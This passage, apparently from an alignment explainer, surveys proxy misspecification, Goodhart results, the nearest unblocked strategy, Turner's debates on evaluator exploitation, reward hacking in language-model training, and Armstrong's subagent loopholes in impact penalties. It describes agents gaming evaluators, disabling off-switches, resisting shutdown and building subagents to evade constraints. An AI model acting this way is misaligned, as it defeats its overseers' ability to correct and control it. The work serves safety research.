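The other remedy is to update the proxy. At regular intervals, people look at the state of the world and either keep the proxy, replace it or switch the agent off. In the worst case this achieves nothing, because before the first check the agent could destroy a vast amount of an attribute the proxy omits for a tiny gain in one it includes. The only safe choice is then to switch the agent off immediately.

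Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore add the assumption that the agent is efficient, meaning that it lowers omitted attributes only as far as it needs to pay for gains in the proxy. People must then choose which attributes to mention by their sensitivity, which is the extra utility per unit of resources spent on an attribute:

sensitivity of attribute i = (∂U/∂sᵢ) / (∂C/∂sᵢ).

If the proxy includes the J attributes with strictly the highest sensitivities, any small enough change that raises the proxy also raises utility. In the logarithm example, each attribute's sensitivity is 1/sᵢ. At (5, 5, 20), this is 0.2 for s₁ and s₂ and 0.05 for s₃, so a proxy that includes s₁ and s₂ is safe to optimise for a while. By the time all three attributes reach 10, their sensitivities are equal and the guarantee no longer holds, so people must stop the agent.

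People also have to act in time. If the guarantee covers changes of up to 2 units and they check once a week, the agent must change the world by no more than 2 units a week. The agent must also not interfere with their ability to change the proxy or switch the agent off, which is hard to ensure with the shutdown designs.

The two remedies guarantee the best outcome only in combination. The agent trades only between the most and the least sensitive attributes, holds everything else fixed, and receives a new proxy at each check. From (2, 8, 20), it would first trade s3 for s1 to reach (11, 8, 11), then trade s1 for s2 to reach (9.5, 9.5, 11), and continue towards 10 each. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that this process converges on the best feasible state if the compactness condition holds, U is concave (roughly, extra units bring diminishing returns) and C is convex (roughly, extra units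 take more and more resources).

Neth objects that people use proxies because they can't measure everything they value, whereas choosing attributes by sensitivity requires them to measure every attribute and its effect on true utility. A less demanding approach is for overseers to stop the agent when they notice things getting worse. If the agent started from the best split in the logarithm example, overseers who couldn't detect a drop in true utility smaller than 0.1 would stop it when s3 had fallen to about 6.6, long before the serious losses. This doesn't guarantee any improvement, and it still requires an agent that changes the world slowly and lets people switch it off.

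### Proxies that mention everything but weigh it wrongly

Including every attribute in the proxy, with only rough weights, may not be enough to escape the theorem. In *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) study proxies that rise with every attribute, as true utility does, but trade the attributes off differently. They assume that the set of feasible states is bounded, and call a state efficient if no attribute can rise unless another falls. For any level η below the best achievable utility, they prove that optimising some proxy of this kind pushes utility to η or below exactly when some efficient state has a utility that low.

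In the logarithm example with a floor of 0.01 on all three attributes, the worst efficient states put almost everything into one attribute. At (29.98, 0.01, 0.01), utility is −5.81, which is worse than the result of omitting s3 altogether. An agent that maximises the proxy 1.01 × s1 + s2 + s3 ends up in this state. The proxy's weights differ by only 1 per cent, but it has no diminishing returns, so the agent puts every spare unit into s1. The proxy 1.1 × ln(s1) + ln(s2) + ln(s3) has a larger error in its weights, but maximising it lowers people's utility by only 0.003. In this example, an error in the function's shape does far more harm than an error in its weights.

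Cross and colleagues also consider a test that a proxy passes if it rarely differs from true utility by more than a small tolerance. In a continuous world, however strict the test is, some proxy passes it and still leads to the worst possible state. One such proxy matches the true utility function almost everywhere but has a thin spike at the worst state. They concede that this proxy isn't particularly natural. Their results show that disastrous proxies exist, but not that training is likely to produce one. Estimating that likelihood would require a probability distribution over the proxies that training produces.

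*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) describes a more natural mistake, in which the proxy gives a small reward for an intermediate goal that is useful only as a step towards the real one. Reaching the real goal brings a large reward but commits the agent to a long stretch with little reward, so an agent that maximises its average reward stays at the intermediate goal forever.

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, come closer to showing that disaster is the usual result. Rewards in their model lie between −1 and 1, so losses are limited. They prove that, under their conditions, a highly capable agent stays above a safety threshold only if its proxy contains at least D/p bits of information about the true reward. p is a capable agent's best chance of bringing about any particular outcome, averaged over the environments it might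 face. D measures how far the threshold lies above what an agent would achieve by optimising an arbitrary goal.

With a threshold of 0.5 and a value of 0.001 for arbitrary goals, D is about 4 bits. If p is one in a million, the proxy needs at least 4 million bits. That is only half a megabyte, so the formula alone doesn't make safety impractical. But Marklund and colleagues argue the real figure is astronomically larger, because an outcome is a whole history of observations. Specifying one safe outcome might take terabytes, and the agent would need millions or billions of alternatives in case the first proved impossible.

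This result covers every proxy with too little information, so it is stronger than a proof that some bad proxy exists. But it assumes that learning the value of one outcome reveals nothing about any other, and learning from human feedback depends on generalising from some cases to others. Marklund and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and extend the proof to groups of outcomes that share a value, but still assume the groups are independent. The argument is therefore more convincing against listing bad outcomes one by one than against learned rewards. Marklund and colleagues also prove that limiting the agent's optimisation can make even a poor proxy useful.

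An agent may also give a little weight to what its evaluation omits. Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, model an agent that gives each unmeasured attribute a fraction of its true weight. They prove that the agent puts too little effort into those attributes and that the result is worse than the best allocation. The result need not be worse than the starting point, and the loss can be modest. In the logarithm example, if the proxy gave ln(s3) a tenth of its proper weight, the agent would leave s3 at 1.43. Utility would be 5.68, compared with 0.81 when the agent ignores s3 completely.

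Wang and Huang also argue that the problem grows as agents get more tools, because each pair of tools can interact in ways that need evaluating. Ten tools form 45 pairs and a hundred form 4,950. Unless spending on evaluation grows as fast as the square of the number of tools, the share of attributes it covers falls towards zero. They conclude that the distortion must grow too, but their proof doesn't establish this. Suppose all attributes matter equally, quality is the square root of effort, and the agent gives measured attributes twice the weight of unmeasured ones. Measuring two attributes out of three lowers quality to 3.8 per cent below the best achievable, but measuring one out of a hundred lowers it by only 0.5 per cent, because the agent still treats the other 99 alike.

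Another line of work sets aside competition for resources and treats the proxy as the true goal plus a random error. The result depends largely on how often very large errors occur. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) finds only a very weak effect when errors follow a bell curve. But if extreme errors are common enough compared with extreme values of the goal, higher scores near the top of the proxy go with lower values of the goal. In *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) allow the error to depend on the goal. They find that this dependence doesn't change the nature of the effect when extreme values of both the goal and the error are rare, and they give an example of harmful overoptimisation when extreme errors are common.

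These papers also define catastrophe differently. In *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024), catastrophe means that extreme optimisation ends up no better than none. This happens in many cases, but in others true value grows without limit despite the error. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) uses the word for true value that falls without limit, which is much closer to what Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove for omitted attributes.

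## Whether a misaligned goal finds the gaps in an aligned one

The theorem on omitted attributes describes an agent that optimises its proxy as far as it can. Training may instead leave an agent with several goals, some aligned and some misaligned, and the aligned ones might work as a veto that nobody had to design. How much they protect people depends on whether the misaligned goals lead the agent to cases the aligned ones don't cover.

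### An agent that wants honesty and money

In *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2022) expect that training neural networks with rewards will favour the goals most consistently correlated with reward, which can include misaligned ones. For example, many tasks require resources, so training might reinforce a goal of acquiring resources alongside the intended goals.

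The hope is that an AI's aligned goals will prevent serious misbehaviour even in situations unlike training. The strongest version of this hope allows for aligned goals that are imperfect and exist alongside misaligned ones. Someone who wants to be rich and honest may exaggerate the condition of a used car but would never forge a will. An AI's aligned goals could rule out the worst actions in the same way, provided they still apply in new situations. Learned goals sometimes carry over. Ngo and colleagues mention InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model that learned to follow instructions in English and also followed them in French.

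One objection is that a strong optimiser will exploit even small loopholes. An AI might learn to want both honesty and as much money as possible, and be able to invent many new ways of making money. If its idea of honesty differs even slightly from ours, some of its schemes will probably meet its standard of honesty but not ours.

Suppose the AI wrongly passes one dishonest scheme in 1,000 as honest, and these mistakes are independent. If it considers ten dishonest schemes, the chance that at least one passes is about 1 per cent. With 1,000 schemes the chance is 63 per cent, and with 10,000 it is almost certain. The AI will choose a dishonest scheme that passes if it pays better than the best honest one. That scheme might be a misleading advertisement or a fraud that ruins millions of people. Ngo and colleagues say only that the outcome may be arbitrarily bad, citing the omitted-attributes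 theorem.

### Patching the pursuit of happiness

This problem is called the nearest unblocked strategy. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of MIRI, explains it in an entry of the same name on Arbital, a site for explanatory articles. Suppose an AI ranks plan X highest, and its programmers add a penalty meant to exclude X and everything like it. The AI may next choose the plan most similar to X that escapes the penalty, because whatever made X score well probably makes similar plans score well too.

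In Yudkowsky's example, programmers give an AI the goal of making people happy. At first it organises files and tells jokes. Then the programmers give it more computing power, and it starts planning to give people heroin. The programmers notice in time and penalise that plan by 100 points, the first of many patches.

| What the programmers penalise | What the AI plans next |
|---|---|
| The AI giving people heroin | Giving them cocaine |
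| Every drug on the list of prohibited drugs | Inventing a happiness drug that isn't on the list |
| The AI forcing any psychoactive drug on people | Building a separate system to administer heroin |
| Any machine forcing heroin on people | Paying humans to administer it |
| Anyone giving people happiness drugs against their will | Advertising heroin so that people take it voluntarily |
| AIs persuading people to use drugs | Helping landladies take out the rubbish |

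All seems well until the AI becomes capable enough to stop anyone from editing it. It then finds that it could alter people's brains to produce extreme levels of natural opiates, and then look after their twitching bodies.

Invented scores show why the quiet period is misleading. Suppose heroin is worth 90 points to the AI, cocaine 85 and jokes 10. The first penalty, of 100 points, lowers heroin to −10, so the AI switches to cocaine and gives up only 5 points. Once the programmers have blocked every drug, it goes back to jokes, but it still ranks plans by the happiness they produce. Any new option that is worth more than 10 points and escapes the patches will bring the problem back. The first penalty would also have failed if heroin had been worth 200 points, because heroin would still have scored 100.

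According to Arbital, this pattern is likely under three conditions. The AI must be searching for whatever achieves its goal, the options must be too varied for anyone to list all the relevant neighbours, and the AI must lack an exact definition of what people value. Noughts and crosses fails the second condition. If a program avoids the centre square, anyone can check that none of the other eight squares is a near-equivalent. Chess has far too many positions to check, but it fails the third condition because the program has an exact definition of winning, so nobody needs to keep patching how it evaluates positions.

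Companies sometimes behave like the AI in the example. When a law bans a profitable practice, they often replace it with a similar one that barely complies.

In a discussion below the entry, Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, agrees with most of this but draws a different lesson. He thinks people probably won't build a system that maximises something while excluding a list of bad solutions, because the approach looks so hopeless. Yudkowsky expects that advanced AIs will at some point maximise something over a rich set of options, even if their designers only meant them to seek human approval. He recommends confining an AI to kinds of plan that people have approved, instead of letting it consider any kind they haven't banned.

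### Learning the rule behind the patches

The alignment researcher Stuart Armstrong proposed that an AI should learn what its patches have in common. He imagines a cleaning robot that knocks over a white vase while hurrying. Its owners add a patch telling it not to break white vases, but it then breaks a blue one, so they add more patches for blue, red and mauve-turquoise vases. A robot that considered the purpose of these patches might conclude that it shouldn't break vases. Even the first patch requires some learning, since the robot has to recognise a white vase in any place and any light.

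Armstrong hopes this would work far beyond vases. With enough varied patches, an AI might work out that it shouldn't imprison small children, although no patch mentions them. He also sees a danger that the AI would instead learn to manipulate the person who writes the patches.

One commenter is optimistic because neural networks tend to learn simple rules that carry over to new examples, and a rule against breaking any vase is simpler than one that lists the colours of vases it covers. A reply points out that the simplest rule can also be the wrong one. If a person gives rewards by pressing a button, the simplest explanation is that the rewards come from the button, and an AI that learns this will try to get the button pressed.

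Arbital's view of examples is more pessimistic. "Poisonous" is a single word, but the set of poisonous molecules is extremely complicated, and the same may be true of "bad ways to make people happy". If so, a few examples might cover only a small part of what people mean. This objection is decisive only if the category is complicated for the AI as well as for a chemist. An AI that has already learned a lot about people may need far fewer examples than one that starts from nothing, though it would still have to apply what it knows to its own plans.

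### Turner's case for imperfect values

Alex Turner, another alignment researcher, thinks that the need for flawless goals comes from a particular way of designing agents. In this design, an actor proposes plans and tries to get a high score from an evaluator. The actor can therefore succeed by fooling the evaluator. The agent is safe only if the evaluator correctly scores every plan the actor can think of, including plans made to fool it. Turner considers this requirement hopeless, and he expects such agents to find the nearest unblocked strategy.

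He compares two children whose mother wants them to work hard. "Evaluation-child" wants his mother to judge that he works hard, while "value-child" wants to work hard. If deceiving her is easier than studying, evaluation-child has a reason to deceive her, but value-child doesn't, because deceiving her gets no work done.

In Turner's next example, value-child is at school, where his friends are talking about the video game Fortnite. He predicts that the conversation would make him daydream in maths class, so he makes an excuse and walks away. His value affects what he will think about later, as well as how he chooses among the options he already has in mind.

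Turner uses "value" to mean something that influences decisions in certain contexts, usually because of past rewards. Someone who loves sweets may have thousands of such small influences. If you removed the one that makes their mouth water when they hear the word "candy", they would still love sweets. An imperfect value can therefore still work, as long as the agent isn't searching for the situation where that value fails worst.

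Ordinary choices favour overrated options, but Turner thinks the effect is usually small. Suppose all the options are equally good and the errors in judging them follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. The best-looking of three options is overrated by about 0.85 on average, and the best-looking of a million by about 4.9. A search aimed at finding errors could pick an option that is overrated by much more.

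Turner argues that an agent able to think about its own thinking would avoid searching for the plan it would rate highest. An AI that valued making diamonds could predict that this search would lead it to illusions and few real diamonds, so it would improve its manufacturing methods instead. His rough program for this agent starts from a plan to do nothing, considers five modifications at a time, and adopts one if it predicts that the change would produce more diamonds.

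In the honesty example, this would mean the AI's honesty helps decide which money-making schemes it thinks about. Like many honest people, it might never look for schemes that only just count as honest. But Turner still expects that a superintelligence that mainly valued something like paperclips, and optimised the whole future for it, would kill everyone.

### What his critics reply

Steven Byrnes, who also works on alignment, replied that the AI and its programmer may disagree about what counts as a trick. If their ideas of a diamond differ, the AI may find a plan that it considers a brilliant way to make diamonds but the programmer considers an exploit. The AI hasn't fooled itself, so it has no reason to avoid the plan. After further discussion, Turner attributed much of the disagreement to unclear writing. He said he objects to agents whose main or only aim is a high score from the evaluator,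 not to agents that use an evaluator along the way.

Byrnes's reply applies directly to the AI that wants both honesty and money. The AI can accept a scheme we would call dishonest without deceiving itself, because its idea of honesty differs from ours. If Turner's argument is right, the AI has less reason to look for such schemes, but it could still come across them while looking for ways to make money.

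Vivek Hebbar suggested a kind of agent that might avoid even these. It would treat its own judgement as an estimate of some ideal standard, so it would expect the plan that scored best in a wide search to have scored well by mistake, and wouldn't run the search. This would protect us only if the AI's ideal were our standard of honesty. Turner doubts that people have an ideal of this kind behind their ordinary values, so he doesn't think an AI would need one.

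Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, questioned whether the distinction was clear. Turner's program for making diamonds generates changes to a plan and keeps those that score better, which looks much like optimising an evaluator's verdict. Turner answered that the two agents would also think up different plans. An agent rewarded for impressing an evaluator would have learned to think about how to exploit the evaluator, whereas one rewarded for diamonds would have learned to think about diamonds. He admitted that he had no satisfactory general definition.

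Shah replied that safety would then depend on the agent's training, which Turner's argument hadn't covered. Instead of value-child, training might produce a child who values challenging work, takes harder and harder courses, and gets worse and worse grades.

Another critic thinks Turner describes an early stage of intelligence. Suppose a pandemic closes value-child's school and he moves to a tropical island, where his grandmother never disciplines him. His old habits no longer keep him working, so he can study only if he makes hard work a conscious goal and plans for it. A capable AI might do this with all its values and combine them into one explicit goal. The critic compares such an AI to a kind person who reasons their way to utilitarianism, drops their moral rules and becomes a well-meaning extremist. The AI would then apply its full search power to the combined goal, including any errors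 in it.

Turner tentatively disagreed. He expects an AI that cares about diamonds not to want to become smarter in a way that would delude it, because it would then make fewer diamonds. But he accepts that even a small change in the strength of a value could sometimes cause a sudden change in behaviour, and he calls this a key source of danger.

### A veto-holder weaker than the proposer

Turner's agent can use everything it knows to stay honest, but a separate veto-holder may know much less than the proposer. In *Robustness to Scale*, Garrabrant (2018) calls a design robust to relative scale if it doesn't depend on its parts being similarly powerful. One of his examples is a system in which one part suggests plans and another looks for problems in them. If the first part becomes much stronger than the second, it may find plans that exploit the second part's weaknesses.

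The arithmetic from the honesty example shows how this happens. Suppose a veto-holder that wrongly passes one bad plan in 1,000 improves until it passes only one in 10,000. Against a proposer that considers 1,000 bad plans, the chance of at least one mistake falls from 63 per cent to about 10 per cent. But if the proposer then considers 10,000 bad plans, the chance is 63 per cent again. To keep the risk constant, the veto-holder's error rate has to fall as fast as the number of bad plans rises. A proposer that understood the veto-holder's mistakes could succeed more often by aiming for them.

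An evaluator that is somewhat stronger than the actor may not be secure either. Turner is about 95 per cent confident that nobody will train an evaluator that is secure against an actor-level intelligence, and about 90 per cent confident of this even if the evaluator is reasonably smarter than the actor.

MIRI describes how the problem could arise inside a single agent in which one part forms beliefs and another uses them to track how well it is doing. If the second part becomes too capable, it may try to fool the first part so that it appears to be doing well. The agent's beliefs would then be accurate only if fooling the first part were harder than succeeding.

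The proposer also needs a reason to exploit the veto-holder. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023) considers helper systems that supervise or check a main AI. A helper is more likely to be exploited if the main AI trains on the helper's verdicts or understands its own situation, and less likely if the main AI's goal has little to do with the helper's output. Veto-holders and harm-estimating guardrails lack this last protection, because the proposer can't carry out a plan without their approval.

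Not everyone thinks relative strength is a fundamental problem. One reader of Garrabrant's post sees no general reason to expect large differences in power between parts, especially if they learn by the same method. Another, commenting on *Robustness to Scale*, is ambivalent because strong empirical evidence is often available. Designers can measure how many bad plans get past a veto-holder, but they would need to repeat the test whenever the proposer improved, and to use a proposer that was trying to get bad plans through.

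### Cases in which a blocked behaviour came back

Elliott Thornley asked other researchers for real examples of the problem that Ngo and colleagues describe. He suggested jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a language model to break its rules. In his view, developers train a constraint into a system that predicts text, and a prompt such as "We're actors on a stage" gets around it. Someone objected that the human, rather than the model, is exploiting the loophole, and Thornley accepted that this was true in a sense.

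Another suggestion was specification gaming in general, meaning any case in which an AI satisfies the letter of its objective in an unintended way. Thornley wanted a narrower kind of case, in which an AI exploits a flaw, someone blocks that behaviour, and the AI switches to a new exploit. Most reports of specification gaming don't qualify because they end at the first exploit.

An old example that comes close is Eurisko, a program by Douglas Lenat that designed fleets for a naval wargame tournament. The rules required each fleet to keep a certain share of its tonnage away from battle as fuel tenders. Eurisko led Lenat to consider warships for that role, and damaged ships at the front then traded places with the fresh ones behind. The organisers found this undesirable and changed the rules from 1982 to make trading places slower. According to Lenat, the changes created more loopholes than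 they closed. One of them made it worthwhile for a damaged ship to fire on itself and sink, so that it wouldn't reduce the fleet's agility.

This fits Thornley's description well. The new tactic also dealt with damaged ships, and the organisers' patch hadn't removed the advantage of getting rid of them. But the constraint came from a rulebook. Eurisko had no aligned goal of its own that could have kept it from looking for loopholes, so we can't tell from this case whether Turner is right.

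The more recent cases come from training language models, where the patches are also penalties in the reward. *RLNVR* (2025) reports a sequence that looks like a nearest unblocked strategy. Under several penalties, including one for echoing text, a model first echoed its prompts, then its system prompts (the standing instructions it receives), and then any familiar text. The paper's explanation is that the penalties added up to more than the usual rewards of 0.1 to 0.8, so the model learned that copying simple text was safer than writing anything creative. The remedy was to cut the penalties by 60 to 75 per cent. If this diagnosis is right, adding another penalty might have made the echoing worse.

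*Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) shows how a patched reward can still have gaps. The reward gives partial credit for reasoning steps, and models often repeat the early steps to collect more. It therefore deducts 0.3 for repeating steps without reaching the exact answer. It also deducts 0.5 for leaving out the required final format, but the total never falls below zero. If a repetitive wrong answer earns 0.2 in partial credit, the repetition penalty alone brings its reward to zero, and the model can then ignore the format without losing any more reward.

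Other developers let the patches change during training. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) describes a model trained only to score well with a learned evaluator. By the end of training, almost all its stories contained the word "galactic", whatever the prompt. The paper's method finds repeated patterns as they emerge and penalises them. This automates the work of the programmers in Yudkowsky's example and can respond to new patterns faster than they could. But it can only penalise a pattern after detecting it, whereas Armstrong wanted the AI to learn what was wrong with patterns nobody had penalised yet.

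Simple penalties sometimes seem to work. *T1* (2025) gave a reward of −1 to responses with repetition, excessive length or garbled text, and reports that this kept training from collapsing. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) still penalises errors in format and in calls to external tools. These examples are weaker evidence that penalties work on faults that are easy to hide. Ngo and colleagues warn that punishing misbehaviour can also reward misbehaviour that supervisors don't notice.

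These faults also fit Arbital's conditions. A program can check whether a response is too long or a tool call has the wrong format, and few similar faults would escape the check and still do the same damage. In this respect they are closer to a square in noughts and crosses than to dishonesty, which can take a new form with every new way of making money.

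## A constraint that binds the agent but not what it builds

An agent can also get round a constraint by building a second agent that the constraint doesn't apply to, even if there is no gap in what the constraint forbids. The shutdown design is meant to prevent this by giving one subagent a reason to veto successors that nobody can stop. Many simpler constraints lack this protection.

### An agent that is content with enough

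Stuart Armstrong made an early version of this argument in 2011, in *Satisficers want to become maximisers*. A satisficer is an agent that is content once its expected utility reaches a set level, which in Armstrong's example is nine paperclips. An agent that is 90 per cent sure it has made ten paperclips expects nine, so it has no reason to turn the rest of the world into paperclips or to keep counting the ones it has.

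An agent that only has to reach a target has no reason to avoid building a maximiser. Suppose it can make ten paperclips itself with a 90 per cent chance of success, or build a machine that will make as many as it can, probably millions. Both plans reach the target, so the agent has no preference between them. One commenter adds that building a machine to gather resources is often a simple and effective way to reach a target, and that the machine may keep running after the target is met.

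Another reader objected that a sensible satisficer would also count its use of resources against a plan. Armstrong replied that such an agent is just a maximiser whose utility has an upper limit. He later wrote that the real problem with satisficers is that their behaviour is undefined. That seems right, because the argument shows that a satisficer is free to build a maximiser, and how likely it is to do so depends on how it picks among acceptable plans.

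### Penalising changes in ability

A more developed way to restrain an agent is to penalise it for its impact on the world, but impact is hard to define without listing every possible side effect. Alex Turner, who later argued that an AI's values needn't be flawless, proposed a method called attainable utility preservation. *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) starts from the observation that harmful accidents tend to interfere with many goals at once. A robot that breaks an expensive machine makes it harder to produce anything the machine could have produced, including whatever the designers should have asked for.

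The designers therefore give the agent a set of auxiliary goals, which can be random, and penalise it for changing its ability to achieve them. Let Qᵢ(s, a) be the reward that the agent could expect under auxiliary goal i if it took action a in situation s and then pursued that goal as well as possible. Later rewards count for less than earlier ones. With ∅ for doing nothing, the penalty for an action is

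Penalty(s, a) = the sum over i of |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|.

The agent receives its ordinary reward minus λ × Penalty(s, a)/Scale(s), where λ sets how cautious it is and Scale(s) is the sum of the Qᵢ(s, ∅). Suppose the agent has two auxiliary goals, on which it could score 10 and 6 after doing nothing but only 4 and 5 after breaking the machine. The penalty is 6 + 1 = 7 and the scale is 10 + 6 = 16. With λ at 0.67, the default in the 2019 experiments, the agent will break the machine only if doing so earns it at least 0.29 extra reward.

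The penalty covers gains in ability as well as losses. An agent that is about to be shut down could hide and so greatly increase its ability to achieve almost any goal, and a penalty on losses alone would not penalise that increase. Nayebi's low-impact component extends this method.

### What counts as doing nothing

An impact penalty compares the actual state of the world with a baseline. The inaction baseline is the state that would have resulted if the agent had never acted. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) shows how this baseline can lead an agent to undo its own work. In the paper's example, the agent earns a reward for taking a vase off a conveyor belt before it reaches the end and breaks. The vase breaks in the baseline, so an intact vase counts as a lasting impact. The agent can therefore do best by taking the vase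 off, collecting the reward and putting it back on the belt to break.

The stepwise inaction baseline avoids this by comparing the result of the agent's latest action with what would have happened if it had done nothing instead. The agent is penalised once, when it removes the vase, and has no reason to put it back. But comparing only the next moment misses delayed effects. If the agent puts a vase on the belt, the vase is still intact one step later. Both papers therefore use what they call a rollout, a prediction of what would follow if the agent then did nothing for a while.

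Krakovna and colleagues also propose their own measure of impact, relative reachability, which averages how much harder each possible state of the world has become for the agent to reach. In its usual form it penalises only losses of reachability.

### Building a subagent without paying for it

Armstrong found a way round these penalties in 2020. In *Subagents and impact measures, full and fully illustrated*, the agent is a robot that moves around a grid one square at a time. It gets its reward the first time any robot steps on a blue button. The one auxiliary goal gives a reward the first time any robot steps on a red button. The agent's ability to achieve this goal depends only on how quickly it could reach the red button. If each turn of delay multiplies a reward by 0.9, an agent eight moves away has an ability of about 0.43. Moving one square closer would raise this to about 0.48 and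 bring a penalty.

Next to the agent are three pieces that it can assemble into a second robot. Under the stepwise inaction baseline, it proceeds as follows.

| Move | Why there is no penalty |
|---|---|
| It assembles the subagent without legs | Its own route to the red button is as short as before |
| It programs the subagent to do nothing for two turns and then whatever it likes | Its route is still the same |
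| It attaches the legs and switches the subagent on | If it set off for the red button now, the idle subagent couldn't get in its way |
| It does nothing from then on | The actual state and the baseline are identical |

Two turns later the subagent is free to do anything, and the agent will never incur a penalty again. Armstrong also gives a more general program for the subagent. If the agent heads for the red button, the subagent helps or hinders it just enough to keep the agent's ability unchanged. Once it's clear that the agent is doing something else, the subagent does as it pleases.

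Rollouts don't necessarily close the loophole. If they assume that the agent will follow a particular policy, the subagent can preserve the agent's ability whenever the agent follows that policy and ignore it otherwise. This strategy fails when the assumed policy is to do nothing, because the agent actually does nothing too and the subagent can't tell the two cases apart. The comparison then works like the inaction baseline, which has a different weakness.

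Armstrong's earlier example, in *Appendix*, makes the danger more obvious. There, the agent can reach the red button only by teleporting, and glowing squares along a corridor give any robot that touches them the power to teleport. The penalty keeps the agent two moves away from every glowing square, so it zigzags along the corridor. If it builds a subagent instead, the subagent can walk straight to a glowing square and teleport to the blue button. The subagent can also promise to teleport to the red button whenever the agent asks, and then take the agent apart. The agent never asks, but the promise keeps the agent's measured ability unchanged.

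### Why the measure misses the subagent

Qᵢ describes what this agent could achieve if it switched to goal i, but doesn't include what the subagent could achieve if it switched too. When the subagent stands beside the red button, the agent is still eight moves away, so the agent's ability is calculated as 0.43, even though the two robots together could press the button on the next turn.

Adding the subagent's ability to the penalty would require defining a subagent. Armstrong points out that a boulder rolling past the button could do the same job as a simple robot. It makes no sense to ask what would happen if the boulder decided to turn south, and it makes little more sense to ask this about a robot whose program can't be changed.

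The loophole works only if the agent gives up control of the subagent. If the agent could say "go south" and the subagent would obey, the agent's own ability would rise to 0.9 and the penalty would apply. So the penalty gives the agent a reason to build subagents that don't obey it, which designers would not want.

The agent doesn't need a second robot either. If it could lock its own legs so that it could only walk in a straight line, it could walk past the red button without being able to turn towards it. Armstrong concludes that an agent can evade any penalty on its possible future actions by restricting those actions in advance. A subagent just lets it choose the restrictions very precisely.

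### Which constraints survive

Under the inaction baseline, the result depends on whether the penalty limits gains in ability or losses.

| What the constraint requires of the agent | Effect of a subagent |
|---|---|
| Never gain the ability to do X | Undermined: the pair can gain the ability, provided they don't use it |
| Keep the ability to do X | Still holds |
| Keep the ability to do X constant | The pair can gain ability but can't lose it |

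This is because the agent and subagent, when both are trying to do X, can do at least as well as the agent can when the subagent sticks to its program. So if the agent's ability must stay above 0.43, the pair's must too, but if the agent's ability must stay below 0.43, the pair's could still be as high as 1.

Armstrong illustrates the middle row with a subagent that has no legs of its own. If the agent gives its legs to an independent subagent, it is penalised because it can no longer reach the red button. It is also penalised if the subagent presses the button unasked, because the button works only once. The agent can still build an obedient subagent without penalty, since it could order that subagent to go to the button.

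Relative reachability belongs in the middle row because it penalises only losses, and attainable utility preservation belongs in the last. Satisfying both halves at once takes more care, but Armstrong thinks a capable agent could manage it. He compares it to someone who spends all their cash but carries a bank card, so they hold very little cash at any moment but could always get more. The subagent only has to bring the penalty below what the agent would otherwise incur for doing something useful.

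Armstrong also considers a measure called "twenty billion questions", which penalises changes in a huge number of variables that describe the world, whoever makes those changes. Changes made by a subagent count too, so the agent gains nothing by handing over the work. A subagent weakens attainable utility preservation into a constraint of this kind, under which the agent and subagent together must not actually push the auxiliary rewards above the baseline. But the auxiliary goals weren't chosen for that purpose, so a random handful of them might leave the subagent almost unrestricted.

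In Armstrong's view, these results damage the spirit of attainable utility preservation, which was meant to stop agents from becoming powerful, much more than that of relative reachability. But the constraint that survives also has a serious gap. In the 2019 experiments, agents penalised only for losing ability disabled their off-switch, since avoiding shutdown didn't reduce their ability. Preserving an agent's ability also doesn't preserve anyone else's. *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) notes that methods of this kind protect the agent's own options, and instead constrains harm to the people the agent is supposed to care for.

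These distinctions apply to the inaction baseline. Under the plain stepwise version, an agent that has finished building its subagent and then does nothing incurs no penalty for gains or losses. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism* (2025) still adopts the stepwise baseline, partly because it doesn't penalise inaction, which is the property Armstrong's agent exploits.

### Turner's revised penalty

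Turner called the problem the main open challenge in measuring impact. He was fairly optimistic about solving it because he thought an agent's own power, unlike human values, should be possible to define cleanly. One reader of *Subagents and impact measures* disagreed, arguing that the penalty can't distinguish subagents from people, and that changing it to restrain subagents might give the agent a reason to stop people from getting good at the auxiliary goals. The reader expected a robust measure to need a lot of detail about the environment and about who is responsible for what. Turner answered that responsibility was a distraction and that simple measures had already worked in complex environments.

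His revised penalty drops the auxiliary goals and measures the agent's ability to achieve its own goal. An agent usually seeks power to get more of its own reward, and it can't get better at that without raising its measured ability. A subagent that kept the measured ability down would also keep down the reward the agent was seeking.

Let V(s) be the most reward the agent could expect from situation s. The revised penalty is

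λ × max(E[V after a] − E[V after ∅], 0) / (V(s) − Q(s, ∅)).

The numerator is the gain in ability from acting instead of waiting. It leaves out the reward from the action itself, so the agent can collect any amount of immediate reward without penalty if doing so doesn't make it more powerful. The denominator is what the agent would give up by waiting one step. Dividing by it keeps the penalty from vanishing when each step changes the agent's power only slightly. In a small test with an off-switch, the agent resisted shutdown only when λ was 0.125 or less. The simplest version of the original penalty had failed at every λ up to 1.

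Armstrong replied that the new penalty still has a loophole. Suppose the agent can finish a subagent on turn 5, and the subagent needs four turns to win the reward. The agent programs the subagent to hold the agent back for one turn before starting work if it is finished on turn 5, but to start immediately if it is finished on turn 6. The reward then arrives on turn 10 in both cases. At each turn of construction, carrying on and pausing are worth the same, so the penalty is zero. Afterwards the agent does nothing and incurs no penalty, so it has escaped the constraint with a delay of one turn.

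Turner basically agreed that an agent able to restrict its own future actions could undermine the measure. He doubted that this was fatal, since earlier objections had exposed design faults that turned out to be fixable, and he left the question open. His revision stops the agent from exploiting a difference between its own goal and the auxiliary ones, which narrows the loophole but doesn't close it. When he finished the series of posts, he gave a 25 per cent chance that a simple formula for avoiding catastrophes exists, and a 65 per cent chance that some version of his method would solve the side-effect problem for most real tasks when the agent is less capable than people.

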